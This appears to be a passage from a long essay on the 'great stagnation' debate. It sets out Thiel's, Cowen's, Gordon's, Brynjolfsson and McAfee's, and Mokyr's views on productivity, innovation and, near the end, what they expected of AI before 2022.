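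The second cause Thiel gave was specialisation. In a passage that Growth Matters' *Peter Thiel* (2011) reproduces, he asked who could compare progress in nanotechnology, cryptography, superstring theory and 610 other disciplines when each takes half a lifetime to master. Outsiders cannot judge a field, so its members judge themselves. He later complained of ever narrower groups of "self-policing experts" who assure the public that all is well. Science could therefore stagnate without anyone being able to notice, which is another reason he relied on income figures. But specialisation causes stagnation only if experts who escape outside scrutiny also do worse work, and Thiel gave little evidence that they do.

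Thiel also thought that Americans had lost their ambition. He admitted that governments could advance science, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had shown, but wrote that a letter from Einstein would now get lost in the White House mail room. The Woodstock festival began three weeks after Americans reached the moon in July 1969, and in hindsight he saw this as the moment when the country turned against progress. The Einstein example makes the earlier government look more decisive than it was. Although the economist Alexander Sachs took the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt in person, the government did little until British scientists concluded that a bomb was practical.

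Thiel suggested in the 2015 interview that failure in a field leads to more failure. After decades of disappointment in the nuclear industry, few parents would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering, so talented people choose software, where recent successes attract more talent. A field could therefore stay stuck even after the original obstacle was gone. Thiel hoped that a few highly visible successes could reverse the process.

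All these causes differ from Cowen's, which is that the easy inventions have run out. If he is right, lighter regulation will achieve little and growth has to wait for new areas of research. If opportunities remain but people have stopped pursuing them, better laws or bolder companies could restore growth quickly. The slowdown is consistent with either explanation. Thiel told audiences that the world had 100 times as many scientists as in 1920, so if progress was slower than it had been then, each scientist was achieving less than 1 percent as much. That could mean that discoveries have become harder or that science has become badly organised. Pollack, a blogger, suggested another possibility, that progress may come in steps, with each major technology creating new opportunities that people pursue until they are used up. In that case, a plateau needs no special cause.

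### Stagnation at the Singularity Summit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded the annual conference of that name with Kurzweil and Thiel in 2006, when it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* reports that Thiel also advised the institute and held a party at his San Francisco home to open the second Summit. At a panel in 2009 he said that once he learned of the singularity, it was natural to join in and "save the world".

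His talk that year was called "Macroeconomics and singularity". MIRI lists an audio recording but no transcript, and The New Atlantis published a live written report. Thiel read out possible dangers and asked the audience to raise their hands for those that worried them. The reporter estimated that 30 percent raised their hands for runaway biotechnology, 20 percent for a war in the Middle East with new weapons, 15 percent for a totalitarian state and 10 percent for robots that kill people. Amid laughter and applause, 30 percent chose a singularity that takes too long to happen. Thiel said this might be the most dangerous of all and that people rarely discussed it.

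He based this on how debt works. Lenders and borrowers rely on future income, so most of them can keep their promises when the economy grows. Suppose a city promises pensions that will take 10 percent of its revenue in 35 years if revenue doubles by then. If revenue stays flat, they will take 20 percent. Thiel argued that rich countries everywhere had made such promises, and that the 2008 financial crisis was really a technology crisis because the expected growth had not come. In the 2011 essay he added that democracies settle disputes by giving most people a share of growth, and that without growth, some people can gain only if others lose. He told the Summit that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

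American productivity growth had weakened before the crisis, as Thiel's explanation requires. But investors have also borrowed recklessly during periods of rapid progress, as they did to build railways in the nineteenth century, so a credit crisis alone is poor evidence of stagnation. A need for growth also doesn't make growth likely.

Thiel said that real wages had been flat since 1973 and that Americans now worked many more hours. A reader of the report objected that the wage figures left out benefits and that average annual hours had fallen from 1,888 in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008. Both could be right about hours, because many more women had taken paid jobs, so the average American may have worked more while the average worker worked less.

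The subject had a larger place at the Summit of 15–16 October 2011 in New York, less than two weeks after Thiel's essay appeared. Thiel gave a talk called "Back to the future", and MIRI lists a recording and a transcript of it. Cowen, the movement's leading critic among economists, shared the programme with Kurzweil. Cowen gave a talk on the great stagnation and then debated the subject with Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute. His announcement on Marginal Revolution, *Singularity Summit*, recommended Thiel's essay as the best introduction to Thiel's views on stagnation. MIRI lists a recording of Cowen's talk but no recording or transcript of the debate. MIRI's programme and Cowen's announcement give only the debate's topic and speakers, not what Vassar argued or how the audience responded.

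### Thiel's objection to Kurzweil

In the 2015 interview, Cowen asked Thiel which number would show that the great stagnation had ended. Thiel rejected the question because he did not think the future was fixed, and he believed the end of stagnation depended on what people did. He made the same objection to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and its charts of accelerating change, because he disliked the idea that all anyone had to do was "sit back, eat popcorn, and watch the movie of the future unfold".

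A defender of Kurzweil could reply that the charts already include people's choices. An insurance company can't predict when one customer will die, but it can predict how many out of a million will die this year. Similarly, computing power rose along a smooth curve while thousands of engineers made their own decisions. The comparison works only while the conditions behind the choices stay roughly the same. Travel speeds rose for far longer than computing power has, through several changes of technology, before levelling off. Kurzweil accepts that any one method can reach its limit, but he expects a successor, and no faster successor to the ordinary jet had taken over by 2015, more than half a century after the Boeing 707.

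Thiel denies that any trend makes the singularity inevitable, but not that it can happen, so his objection is consistent with his 2009 call for a good singularity. The objection applies more strongly to the first step of Good's intelligence explosion than to later ones. Someone must first build a machine that can design better machines, and whether anyone does depends on the funding, laws and ambition that Thiel had in mind. Once such machines did the designing, human ambition would matter much less to the pace of progress.

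It applies equally to Gordon, who projected slow growth to 2040. But a theory that explains everything by human choice is hard to test, because any outcome can count as what people chose. Thiel had a stronger, factual argument against Kurzweil. In a later talk he said that Kurzweil's utopia and Hollywood's stories about killer robots both assumed rapid acceleration, while actual progress had been slow for some time.

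### The replies from Eric Schmidt and George Gilder

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, debated Thiel at a Fortune conference in July 2012. According to *Transcript* (Barnett, 2012), Schmidt said that globalisation had lifted a couple of billion people out of poverty, that nearly everyone would soon have access to the world's information, and that Moore's law would hold for about another decade. He thought the pace was accelerating. Thiel replied that poor countries could grow by copying what already worked, and that only rich countries needed new technology to grow. If he was right, growth in China is weak evidence about whether invention has slowed.

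Schmidt blamed America's slow wage growth on bad government, welfare spending and demography. He said the decades before 1972 had benefited from a favourable age structure like China's. Demography can explain slower growth in output per person, but the main American slowdown was in output per hour. Hours per person rose between 1972 and 1996. Thiel saw Schmidt's answer as a concession, because if politics and demography now decided how fast incomes grew, technology was no longer a powerful force.

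The best-known exchange was about Google's cash, which Thiel put at between $30 billion and $50 billion. He argued that with interest rates near zero and technology supposedly accelerating, the company should have been able to invest all of it at a large profit, so it must have run out of ideas. Schmidt answered that recruitment, property and regulation, not only money, limited a company's growth, and pointed to the success of the Chrome browser. In Marginal Revolution's *Thiel v. Schmidt* (2012), Cowen called Thiel's point the "knockout punch" and said the behaviour of technology leaders was the best argument for the great stagnation. Mehta (2012), in *36 of tech's most powerful disruptors*, reported a consensus at the conference that Schmidt's optimism had won, though Thiel may have had the better lines.

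Cowen's readers gave ordinary reasons for a company to hold so much cash. Companies paid tax when they brought foreign profits home, and a reserve let them pursue a later idea without borrowing from banks. One reader said that a working financial system lends a company's savings to others, so one firm's lack of ideas should not hold back the whole economy. Low interest rates everywhere are better evidence of a general lack of ideas than one company's accounts, though weak demand can also cause them.

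George Gilder, a writer known for promoting supply-side economics, debated Thiel at Stanford in 2012. According to The Stanford Review's *Debating the Future of Technology*, Gilder called air travel one of the most stupendous technological successes of his lifetime and said it was still improving rapidly. He wasn't worried about energy because he thought newly discovered natural gas could supply the American economy for 200 years. But he agreed with Thiel that regulation held technology back and that the culture had developed a "massive revulsion" towards it.

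Gilder's argument about energy held up better than Thiel's. Companies were learning to extract oil and gas by fracking, or breaking open rock with high-pressure fluid, and in 2015 Thiel told Cowen he was surprised by how far oil prices had fallen. He still doubted that fracking was a great innovation, since about $450 billion had gone into it in four or five years and its founders had made much smaller fortunes than those of Silicon Valley. But profits are a poor measure of a technology's value, because when competition drives prices down, most of the benefit goes to customers.

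### The investor's interest

Thiel stood to gain from his diagnosis. According to the manifesto, Founders Fund aims both to support technological development and to earn outstanding returns for its investors. The firm and its staff supplied about 20 percent of the money it managed. If investors came to believe that ambitious technology was rare and neglected, companies in its portfolio such as the rocket maker SpaceX would look more valuable. Lighter regulation would help its drug and energy companies. *Our Straussian Technocracy*, published in Liberties, calls the ideologies of Thiel and other technology investors self-serving.

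In *What Happened to the Future?*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, a reader replying to clay (2011) made nearly the opposite complaint, that Thiel had helped create the problem by backing Facebook and other trivial companies. Thiel answered that Facebook and Twitter could be excellent businesses without being enough to raise living standards across a country. He thought people too readily took one company's success as a sign of general progress.

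Schmidt had an interest too, since Google benefited from the belief that technology was transforming the world. Neither man's interest affects the productivity figures, which government statisticians compile. Thiel's interest is a better reason for caution about the causes and remedies he proposed, because the evidence for them is thinner. Gibney admitted that the firm had no direct evidence for its strategy of backing difficult technology. He relied on the record of venture capital, whose average returns had been negative since 1999, and blamed those returns on the industry's turn from transformative companies to trivial ones. But 1999 was close to the peak of the internet bubble, and funds that paid bubble prices would probably have lost money on ambitious companies as well.

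## The optimists: Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Mokyr against Gordon

Thiel inferred from flat wages that technology had slowed down. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who studied the economics of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded from similar figures that it had sped up. They made their case in the e-book *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and at greater length in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). The economic historian Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, instead based his optimism on the history of scientific instruments.

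### Fast technology and slow incomes

The e-book began with American unemployment, which rose by more than 5.7 percentage points between May 2007 and October 2009. By 2010 companies were again spending almost as much on equipment and software as they ever had, but they weren't hiring. In *Race Against The Machine*, a summary of the e-book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) agreed with the stagnation writers that median income had stopped growing robustly, but disagreed about why. They thought computers were improving so fast that many people's skills had lost their value, while owners of capital and a few "superstars" took most of the gains. The second book calls the gains "bounty" and the widening differences "spread".

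This could explain why the median family's income fell behind the average, which by Kenworthy's figures accounts for more than half of the slowdown in median income. The rest came from slower growth in the whole economy, which is harder to blame on fast technology. Software that does a worker's job raises output per hour, so if companies had been replacing workers unusually quickly, labour productivity should have grown unusually quickly. Instead, its growth fell by more than half after 2005. Unemployment fell to about 3.5 percent by the end of 2019 even though computers kept improving, so the recession probably explains most of the jobs missing in 2010.

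Brynjolfsson and McAfee therefore had to explain why fast technical progress might not raise productivity for a long time, and they pointed to the electrification of factories. In *The key to growth?*, a TED talk, Brynjolfsson (2013) said that productivity in American factories did not rise for 30 years after they began to electrify. The first managers replaced their steam engines with electric motors and changed little else. The next generation redesigned the factories, and productivity often doubled or tripled. The computer, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, and Brynjolfsson thought companies had not yet reorganised themselves around it. He later developed this delay into a theory of productivity statistics, the J-curve. Gordon believed that most of the reorganisation had already happened and had produced the fast growth of 1996–2004.

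### The second half of the chessboard

Brynjolfsson and McAfee borrowed a story from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to explain why computers had surprised even experts. The inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the harvest of one large field. After all 64 he owes 2^64 − 1, or about 18 quintillion, a heap bigger than Mount Everest.

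A chapter that accompanies WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012) applies the story to business computing. American statisticians made information technology a category of investment in 1958. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 32 doublings take 48 years, so the economy entered the second half of the board in 2006. The evidence was a run of sudden successes. In 2004 the best vehicle in a driverless race across the Mojave Desert covered less than eight miles of a 150-mile course, and the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving in traffic as an example of a task that computers could not easily take over. By October 2010 Google's cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only minor help from a person. In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

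The date of 2006 depends heavily on the assumptions. A doubling time of two years would put the halfway point in 2022, and a doubling time of one year would put it in 1990. Nothing special happens halfway either, since every square holds twice as much as the one before. But the story explains why a new ability can seem to come from nowhere. If driving a car took a billion times the computing power of a 1958 machine, thirty doublings would provide it in 2003. In 2000, after 42 years of progress, computers would still have had only a quarter of the required power.

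Better software added to the effect. The chapter cites the computer scientist Martin Grötschel, who found that computers solved a standard optimisation problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. For that problem, hardware power doubled every 18 months and algorithmic efficiency roughly every year.

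The effect on economic growth depends on how much each doubling of computing power adds to output. If every doubling adds 0.5 percent, computers contribute a third of a percentage point to annual growth in both halves of the chessboard. Growth accelerates only if later doublings add more than earlier ones. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected this because each doubling would open up more uses, but productivity growth had been falling since about the time they thought the second half began.

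A successful demonstration can also be a long way from a widely used product. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the challenge of automatic driving had "largely been met". In its report on the TED talk, the technology news site MacSurfer repeated an expectation that driverless cars would probably be on the roads in large numbers by 2020, but there were very few that year.

### Free copies and new combinations

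In the TED talk, Brynjolfsson described the new machine age as "digital, exponential and combinatorial". Companies can copy digital goods perfectly for almost nothing, so a successful program can reach millions of users within weeks. Many of these goods are free, so they have no weight in GDP. He estimated that GDP missed more than $300 billion a year in free internet goods and services. That was under 2 percent of American GDP in 2013. If the whole amount had appeared over the previous ten years, counting it would have raised annual growth by less than 0.2 percentage points.

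Brynjolfsson and McAfee's combinatorial argument was a direct answer to Cowen's metaphor of low-hanging fruit. An invention, unlike a picked fruit, remains available, and people can build others from it. In a few weeks, one of Brynjolfsson's undergraduates wrote an application that reached 1.3 million users. He could do it so quickly because he built it on Facebook, which ran on the web, which ran on the internet. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that even if technology stopped advancing, people could never exhaust the possible combinations of what already existed.

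The arithmetic supports the optimists. The economist Charles Jones treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each available ingredient, so N ingredients give 2^N recipes. Salt, flour and water give eight, including the empty one. Each new ingredient doubles the number. The last column below shows how long it would take to try every recipe at one million a year.

| Ingredients | Possible pairs | Possible recipes | Time to try every recipe |
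|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 9 hours |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million | 1 year |
| 30 | 435 | about 1.1 billion | about 1,100 years |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.1 million years |

Nearly all of these recipes are useless, however, and finding the good ones takes work. In *Recombinant growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a model of economic growth in which researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, as plant breeders cross existing varieties. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is less the supply of possible ideas than people's ability to turn them into something usable, because possible combinations multiply so fast that their number soon stops affecting the growth rate.

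Suppose a laboratory starts with 100 useful ideas, can test 1,000 pairs of ideas a year, and finds that one pair in 100 yields a new useful idea. It gains ten useful ideas a year whether it has 4,950 untested pairs or five million. Its stock of ideas grows by 10 percent in the first year but by only 5 percent a year once it has 200. To keep growing at 10 percent, it would have to expand its testing by 10 percent every year.

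Recombination is a good reply to the claim that ideas run out, but it doesn't imply that growth will speed up. That would require cheaper testing or researchers who are better at guessing which combinations will work. The student could test an application by releasing it, but a company that combines two drugs has to run clinical trials. This difference fits Thiel's contrast between bits and atoms.

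### Mokyr on instruments and imagination

In a 2013 article for the economics site VoxEU, Mokyr replied to Gordon and Cowen that technology makes testing and discovery easier by supplying the instruments that science depends on. An invention in one field therefore allows discoveries in another, which lead to further inventions. He compared scientific tools to ladders that keep getting taller, so that people can reach the upper branches after they have picked the fruit on the lower ones.

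Mokyr (2014) gives the history in more detail in *Secular Stagnation*, a collection of essays by economists. Torricelli's barometer of 1643 showed that the atmosphere has pressure, and the vacuum pump showed that a vacuum is possible. Both discoveries helped inspire the first steam engines. Chemists at first used Volta's battery of 1800 mainly to explore elements and compounds, and the chemical industry grew out of what they learned. Better microscopes in the early nineteenth century prepared the way for the germ theory of disease. Mokyr thought computers would matter more in the long run as research tools than through their direct effect on output. William Perkin found the first aniline dye by luck in 1856, whereas researchers can now simulate a material on a computer before they make it.

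Computers also help people find what others already know. According to the VoxEU article, databases improved faster than knowledge accumulated, so twentieth-century science did not become too large to search, as one might have feared. This is relevant to Thiel's worry about specialisation, because an engineer can look up an answer without mastering the field it came from. But Thiel was troubled most by outsiders' inability to judge whether the experts are right, and searching does not give them that ability.

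Mokyr's history is a convincing account of how science and technology feed each other, but it is weaker as a forecast because this feedback also operated throughout the slowdown. One of his main examples, the method for moving genes between organisms, dates from the early 1970s, just when American productivity growth fell. He could answer that instruments take a long time to produce results. X-ray crystallography began in 1912 and helped reveal the structure of DNA some forty years later. But with delays that long, decades of slow growth would neither confirm nor refute the theory. The ladder comparison also leaves out the cost of the ladders. If each costs more than the last and reaches only slightly more fruit, growth can slow while the tools improve.

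Mokyr also argued that there will always be demand for invention, because solutions create new problems. Antibiotics led to resistant bacteria, fertiliser polluted water, and fossil fuels warmed the climate. This undermines Gordon's assumption that inventions meet needs permanently. But inventions that repair the damage from earlier ones may only maintain living standards, and Mokyr admitted that some coming advances would not be net progress.

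Mokyr blamed much of the pessimism on a "very human shortfall of imagination". Nobody in 1914 could have foreseen video-game programmers or guards against identity theft, and he expected future occupations to look just as strange. This is a good argument against Gordon's list of predicted inventions, which could easily omit something as large as the computer. It gives little indication of how much the missing inventions would be worth. New occupations show that people replaced by machines can find other work, but a new job, such as Mokyr's example of the canine psychiatrist, need not be productive.

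In October 2025 Mokyr won half of the Nobel prize in economics for his historical work on what makes growth self-sustaining. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of growth in which new products displace old ones. The award recognised Mokyr's explanation of past growth, so it is not evidence for his forecast.

In a November 2026 interview on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, he called investment in AI "something of a speculative bubble" but did not consider this abnormal. He favoured moving faster anyway, because ageing populations and climate change are urgent problems. When a host asked whether AI might mostly repeat existing knowledge, he answered that much innovation recombines old ideas, and that people can combine only the ideas they can find. He worried more about institutions than about AI, especially whether societies would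 keep tolerating heretical ideas and whether dominant firms would still face competition.

Mokyr also said in the interview that technological progress is the one thing that "doesn't run into diminishing returns", and that there is no evidence that people will ever run out of ideas. These claims are separate, because a society might never run out of ideas and still need more researchers to find each one.

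### The debates at Techonomy and TED

Cowen and Brynjolfsson debated at the Techonomy conference in Tucson in late 2011. In his opening statement, published by the business magazine Worth, Cowen said that median income had not risen since 1997 and that the country had added no net jobs in a decade. Using total factor productivity, he estimated that Americans were generating new ideas at about a sixth of the rate of the 1920s and 1930s. Gordon's averages for 1920–70 and for the slow years since 1970 give a ratio closer to a quarter. Cowen also said that energy, schools and health care were getting worse, and that the technology industry was struggling to make up for them.

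Cowen also tried to answer Brynjolfsson's productivity figures in advance, saying they reflected what companies gained "by laying people off". A company that dismisses its least productive workers raises its output per hour, but it can't do so every year. Cowen was largely right about the latest figures, since output per hour jumped in 2009 and 2010, after mass layoffs, and then grew slowly. But his explanation fits the late 1990s badly, because productivity and employment both grew quickly then.

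Finally, Cowen pointed out that jobs had disappeared in years when output fell, so he blamed too little growth rather than too much technology. Brynjolfsson and McAfee noted in their summary that companies were still not hiring after output and profits had recovered. But that too is compatible with weak demand, which they accepted as part of the explanation.

Gordon and Brynjolfsson spoke one after the other at TED in Long Beach in February 2013. Gordon (2013), in *The death of innovation, the end of growth*, presented his headwinds and challenged the audience to match Edison and Bell. Brynjolfsson began, "Growth is not dead". He showed American GDP per person as an almost straight line on a logarithmic scale and called this an acceleration in real terms. A straight line on that scale means a constant percentage growth rate, so the economy adds more dollars each year only because the same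 percentage applies to a larger total.

Brynjolfsson also said that productivity had grown faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. That was true of the decade averages, but the 2000s included both the end of the internet revival and the start of the slowdown. By Gordon's figures, growth in output per hour roughly halved after 2004.

In the discussion that followed, according to MacSurfer, Brynjolfsson asked why it would be bad if robots let people work less. Gordon replied that earlier retirement would add to the cost of pensions and health care. He ended by warning that robots would enrich their owners and leave others without work. That warning fits poorly with his own forecast, because robots that replaced large numbers of workers would make output per hour grow quickly.

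The host, Chris Anderson, asked the audience to choose between indoor plumbing and the internet. Plumbing won by 60 to 40, a much closer result than Gordon usually got when he asked audiences to choose between plumbing and only the last ten years of inventions. Almost everyone who voted on the future expected progress to accelerate, which is unsurprising at a technology conference.

### Which part of the past to extend

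By this time the two sides agreed on much of the record. Brynjolfsson and McAfee accepted that typical incomes had stagnated and inequality had risen, but they attributed the inequality to rapid technological change, while Gordon counted it as a separate headwind. Brynjolfsson still described productivity as healthy in 2013, but weak figures in the following years made that view hard to defend. In his 2014 essay Mokyr granted that the economy might face some headwinds, but he thought GDP and productivity statistics missed much of the progress because they were designed for a "steel-and-wheat economy".

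A Cato Institute panel with Brynjolfsson and Gordon clarified the difference over measurement. According to Equitable Growth's *Cato Institute Conference*, economists usually ask how fast the cost of producing the current set of marketed goods is falling. Brynjolfsson wanted to know how fast the cost of staying equally well off is falling. The second cost can fall faster if, for example, a free phone map replaces an atlas that a family used to buy.

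The main disagreement was about the future. Gordon extrapolated past growth in output per hour. Brynjolfsson said that a forecast should start from the causes of growth, and he extrapolated the improvement of computers. Mokyr warned that history is a bad guide to the future, but he also extrapolated a past trend, the improvement of scientific instruments. Popely (2016) reported the same division in Mokyr's debate with Gordon at Northwestern in April 2016, where Gordon cited economic statistics and Mokyr cited advances in science.

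All three relied on the past, but on different parts of it. Gordon's series has the considerable advantage of measuring what he wanted to predict, but it can't be used to foresee a change, and the same method would have missed the slowdown after 1973. The optimists' series might show a change early, but computers and instruments had improved through decades of both fast and slow growth, so their improvement alone is a poor predictor of when growth will rise.

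### Faster growth without a singularity

Brynjolfsson and McAfee took the chessboard from Kurzweil, along with the idea that exponential trends deceive people. They also thought technology was accelerating, and McAfee defended that position against Gordon in an online debate run by The Economist, as Knowledge Problem's *Economist Debate on Technological Progress* describes. But they did not argue that machines would take over the design of better machines, the step on which Good's intelligence explosion depends. In 2012 they described computers as "lousy general problem solvers" with little creative ability. *The Second Machine Age* mentions the singularity only briefly and leaves open whether it will happen.

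Their advice also depended on people remaining useful. Brynjolfsson told the TED audience that a team with neither a grandmaster nor a supercomputer had won a chess tournament open to mixed teams of people and computers. He concluded that people should race with machines rather than against them. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

Brynjolfsson expected the new machine age to take at least a century to have its full effects, as an industrial revolution would. If computers eventually did as much as electricity and the engine, output per hour might again grow by 2.82 percent a year, as it did from 1920 to 1970. It would then double in about 25 years, instead of the 58 years it would take at Gordon's forecast of 1.20 percent. That would greatly change living standards, but it would be a return to an earlier growth rate.

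Mokyr came closer to Kurzweil when he described science and technology as a self-reinforcing process that "seems unbounded". Kurzweil similarly held that each stage provides the tools for the next. In Mokyr's version, though, scientists and engineers still do the work, and the process can stop if a society no longer tolerates new ideas. He gave no date for a take-off and no growth rate.

The optimists' forecast was harder to test than Gordon's because it contained no numbers. Brynjolfsson later gave a number when he bet Gordon on American productivity growth in the 2020s.

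## What stagnation theorists expected of AI before 2022

Gordon, Cowen and Thiel all wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) in the decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They disagreed about AI more than they had about the slowdown. Gordon regarded AI as a late stage of the computer revolution. Cowen expected it to end the stagnation, though mainly for a minority of workers. Thiel suspected that excitement about AI was a symptom of stagnation.

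### Gordon's gradual robots

In a newspaper article late in 2012, Gordon dismissed 3-D printing and small robots and called Google's driverless car "bizarre ground for optimism". Kevin Drum, writing for Mother Jones (2012), objected that Gordon had left out the most important future innovation, artificial intelligence. In 2014, Gordon included AI among the inventions he expected but judged it minor. He explained why in 2018, when he picked four technologies that might raise productivity over the next 25 years and looked at what each could do so far.

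Manufacturers used 3-D printing for dental crowns and aircraft engines, but it was better suited to small batches than to mass production on the scale of the car industry, which makes 17 million vehicles a year. Driverless cars could not handle snow-covered lane markings or unmarked rural roads in the dark. Gordon thought long-distance truck drivers would be the first to lose their jobs to driverless vehicles. He expected city deliveries to change less, because the driver also carries the parcels to the door.

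In *Why Robots Will Not Decimate*, Gordon (2016) accepted that engineers would build robots able to do several jobs. But he expected "a long and gradual process" before they replaced many people in services, transport or construction, where slow productivity growth was holding back the whole economy. Robots had worked in factories since 1961, but Gordon played a game he called "find the robot" in shops, restaurants, hotels and hospitals, and had yet to find one. At a Pentagon competition in 2015, the winning robot took 45 minutes to do chores such as climbing steps and turning a valve, which a person would finish in ten minutes at most.

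The fourth technology was AI, which Gordon said was nothing new. People were already using it when they spoke to an automated phone line or bought a book that Amazon had recommended. It had replaced most travel agents and was taking over legal searches from young lawyers. Corporate leaders told the consultancy McKinsey that big data and advanced analytics had so far raised their revenue or cut their costs by less than 1 percent. Gordon concluded that AI had been replacing jobs for at least two decades and would continue to do so at a steady pace.

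This argument depends on how broadly one defines AI. A program that recommends books and a program that writes other programs both count as AI, but the small effect of the first is poor evidence about the effect of the second. Gordon's argument about deliveries was stronger, because he identified a part of the job that better driving software would not change.

Gordon also criticised the Oxford economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk from computers. He took this as a forecast that the jobs would disappear within 20 years, and pointed out that the country had added 10.1 million jobs in the next four years. But Frey and Osborne had estimated which occupations computers might become able to do, so the job figures are stronger evidence against Gordon's reading than against the original estimate.

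American patents rose by 27.9 percent between 2006 and 2016, faster than in the decade before, and Gordon called the pace of innovation frenetic. But he doubted its effect on output. Mokyr suggested that technology might soon change life as much as it had in the 150 years since the American Civil War. Productivity had grown by roughly 2 percent a year over that period, which multiplies output per hour about nineteen times. In response, Gordon calculated that fitting the same change into 50 years would require growth of about 6 percent a year, more than twice the average of 1920–70. AI could raise productivity growth to well below 6 percent and still prove Gordon's own forecast of 1.20 percent much too low.

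### Cowen's *Average Is Over*

In the first chapter of *Average Is Over* (September 2013), reproduced on the book's Barnes & Noble page, Cowen wrote that technologies already emerging would probably lead the rich countries out of the great stagnation. He meant machine intelligence, his loose term for anything that lets machines do work that used to need a clever person, whether people called it AI, software or a smartphone. He wrote of Google's driverless cars, "This technology works," and believed that computers were close to understanding all of ordinary human language.

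Cowen's main subject was who would gain. He reasoned that the benefits of cheaper production go to whatever is scarce. Farnam Street's *Average Is Over* quotes his list of what is scarce (good land, natural resources, intellectual property and skilled people with unusual abilities) and what is plentiful (unskilled labour and ordinary savings). Workers whose skills complement computers therefore earn more as computers improve, while those who compete with computers earn less. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Average Is Over*, he expected only 10 to 15 percent of people to be in the favoured group. In a paragraph from the end of the book, reproduced in Truthdig's *One Man's Brave New World*, he foresaw "two nations", one fantastically successful and the other containing everyone else.

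In a newspaper essay based on the book, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Wealth, Not Robots, Makes Us Lazy*, Cowen wrote that the favoured group would include, besides programmers, conscientious people, people with a flair for marketing, managers who can motivate talented staff, and people willing to take a computer's advice. He thought people with delicate feelings would suffer because software would make it easier to measure how well each person worked.

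Cowen's model for this was freestyle chess, in which teams can combine people and computers, an example Brynjolfsson had also used. A practised person with a computer usually beat a computer playing alone, even though the computer was far stronger than the person. The best human partners were often not the best chess players, because strong players were too tempted to overrule the computer. Good partners ran two or three programs, looked for positions where the programs' analyses differed, and had them analyse those positions more deeply.

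Cowen himself recognised that the comparison also shows the main difficulty with his forecast. Two months after the book came out, he reported in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) that the human contribution might soon disappear. Around 2008 the best teams had beaten the best programs in ninety-minute games. By 2013 some enthusiasts on a chess forum thought that people no longer added anything at that speed, though they still helped when a team had a day for each move. As programs approach perfect play, they disagree less often, and it becomes harder for a person to tell which one to trust.

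Suppose a program reads 90 percent of medical scans correctly, and a specialist who checks its work corrects half of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 1 percent of its correct answers. Together they get about 94 percent right, so the specialist adds about four percentage points. When the program reaches 99 percent, the same specialist corrects half a percentage point of mistakes but introduces about one point of new ones, so the program does better alone. Cowen also used medical scans as his example, and imagined someone who adds value for thirteen years and then, one day, adds none.

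The skills that put a worker in the top 15 percent may lose their value as machines improve. Cowen's division of the labour market could be a stage that each occupation passes through at a different time, rather than a lasting split between two kinds of people. The American Interest (2013) reports that he saw the mechanisation of chess as a small-scale version of how many industries would develop, starting with a human expert whose computer adds little.

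### From the plateau to the exit

*Average Is Over* (2013) is compatible with *The Great Stagnation* (2011). In the earlier book, Cowen wrote that the plateau would end when some new field began to yield large returns, and in the later one he identified that field as artificial intelligence. He still complained of slow progress outside computing, contrasting the iPhone with air travel and American schools.

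The two books fit together less well on what would count as an end to stagnation. In 2011 Cowen relied heavily on slow growth in median family income. But if the most successful 15 percent of people receive 40 percent of all income, and their incomes rise by 5 percent a year while everyone else's stay the same, average income grows by a healthy 2 percent in the first year and median income doesn't grow at all. In the future Cowen described in 2013, GDP growth could therefore recover while median income, his earlier evidence of stagnation, stayed flat.

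He was also too early when he wrote in 2013 that the effect of machine intelligence on economic statistics was "trending up". American productivity growth stayed weak for several more years.

Cowen welcomed GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, when it appeared in mid-2020. But when he told TED in May 2021 that the stagnation was ending, he credited science and medicine. The first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 had come into general use about five months earlier. This was a different way out of stagnation from the one in *Average Is Over*. Vaccines protect people regardless of how well they work with computers, so they are closer to the broadly shared inventions, such as electricity, whose absence Cowen had lamented in 2011. They would do less for the productivity statistics, which don't directly include the value of lives saved.

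### Thiel on complements and hype

In *Zero to One* (2014), a book of advice on starting companies, Thiel's central claim about computers was that they "are complements for humans, not substitutes," as quoted in *Man and Machine*, a set of notes on the book. He argued that people make plans and judge complicated situations, while computers process large amounts of data. Shortform describes his example, a 2012 Google experiment in which a supercomputer scanned 10 million YouTube videos and learned to identify a cat with 75 percent accuracy, a task that is easy for a small child.

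On the economic side, Thiel argued in Conversations with Bill Kristol (2016) that workers have most to fear from people like themselves, because those are the people they compete with. In his view, globalisation was frightening because it brought in foreign workers who had similar abilities and accepted much lower pay, but computers were so unlike people that the two could divide the work.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the difference alone, because a machine can produce the same result by other means. A tractor is nothing like a horse, but it did the horse's work more cheaply, and farmers stopped keeping horses. The cat example was also soon out of date, since by 2015 image-recognition programs made fewer errors than a human tester on a standard collection of photographs. Cowen's account is better on this point because it allows a complement to become a substitute.

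According to Shortform's *Humans and Technology*, Thiel did not rule out strong AI, meaning machines that could outdo people at everything, but he thought it was so far beyond existing technology that it was not worth worrying about in the twenty-first century. His call for a good singularity five years earlier was a claim about what would help rather than a forecast.

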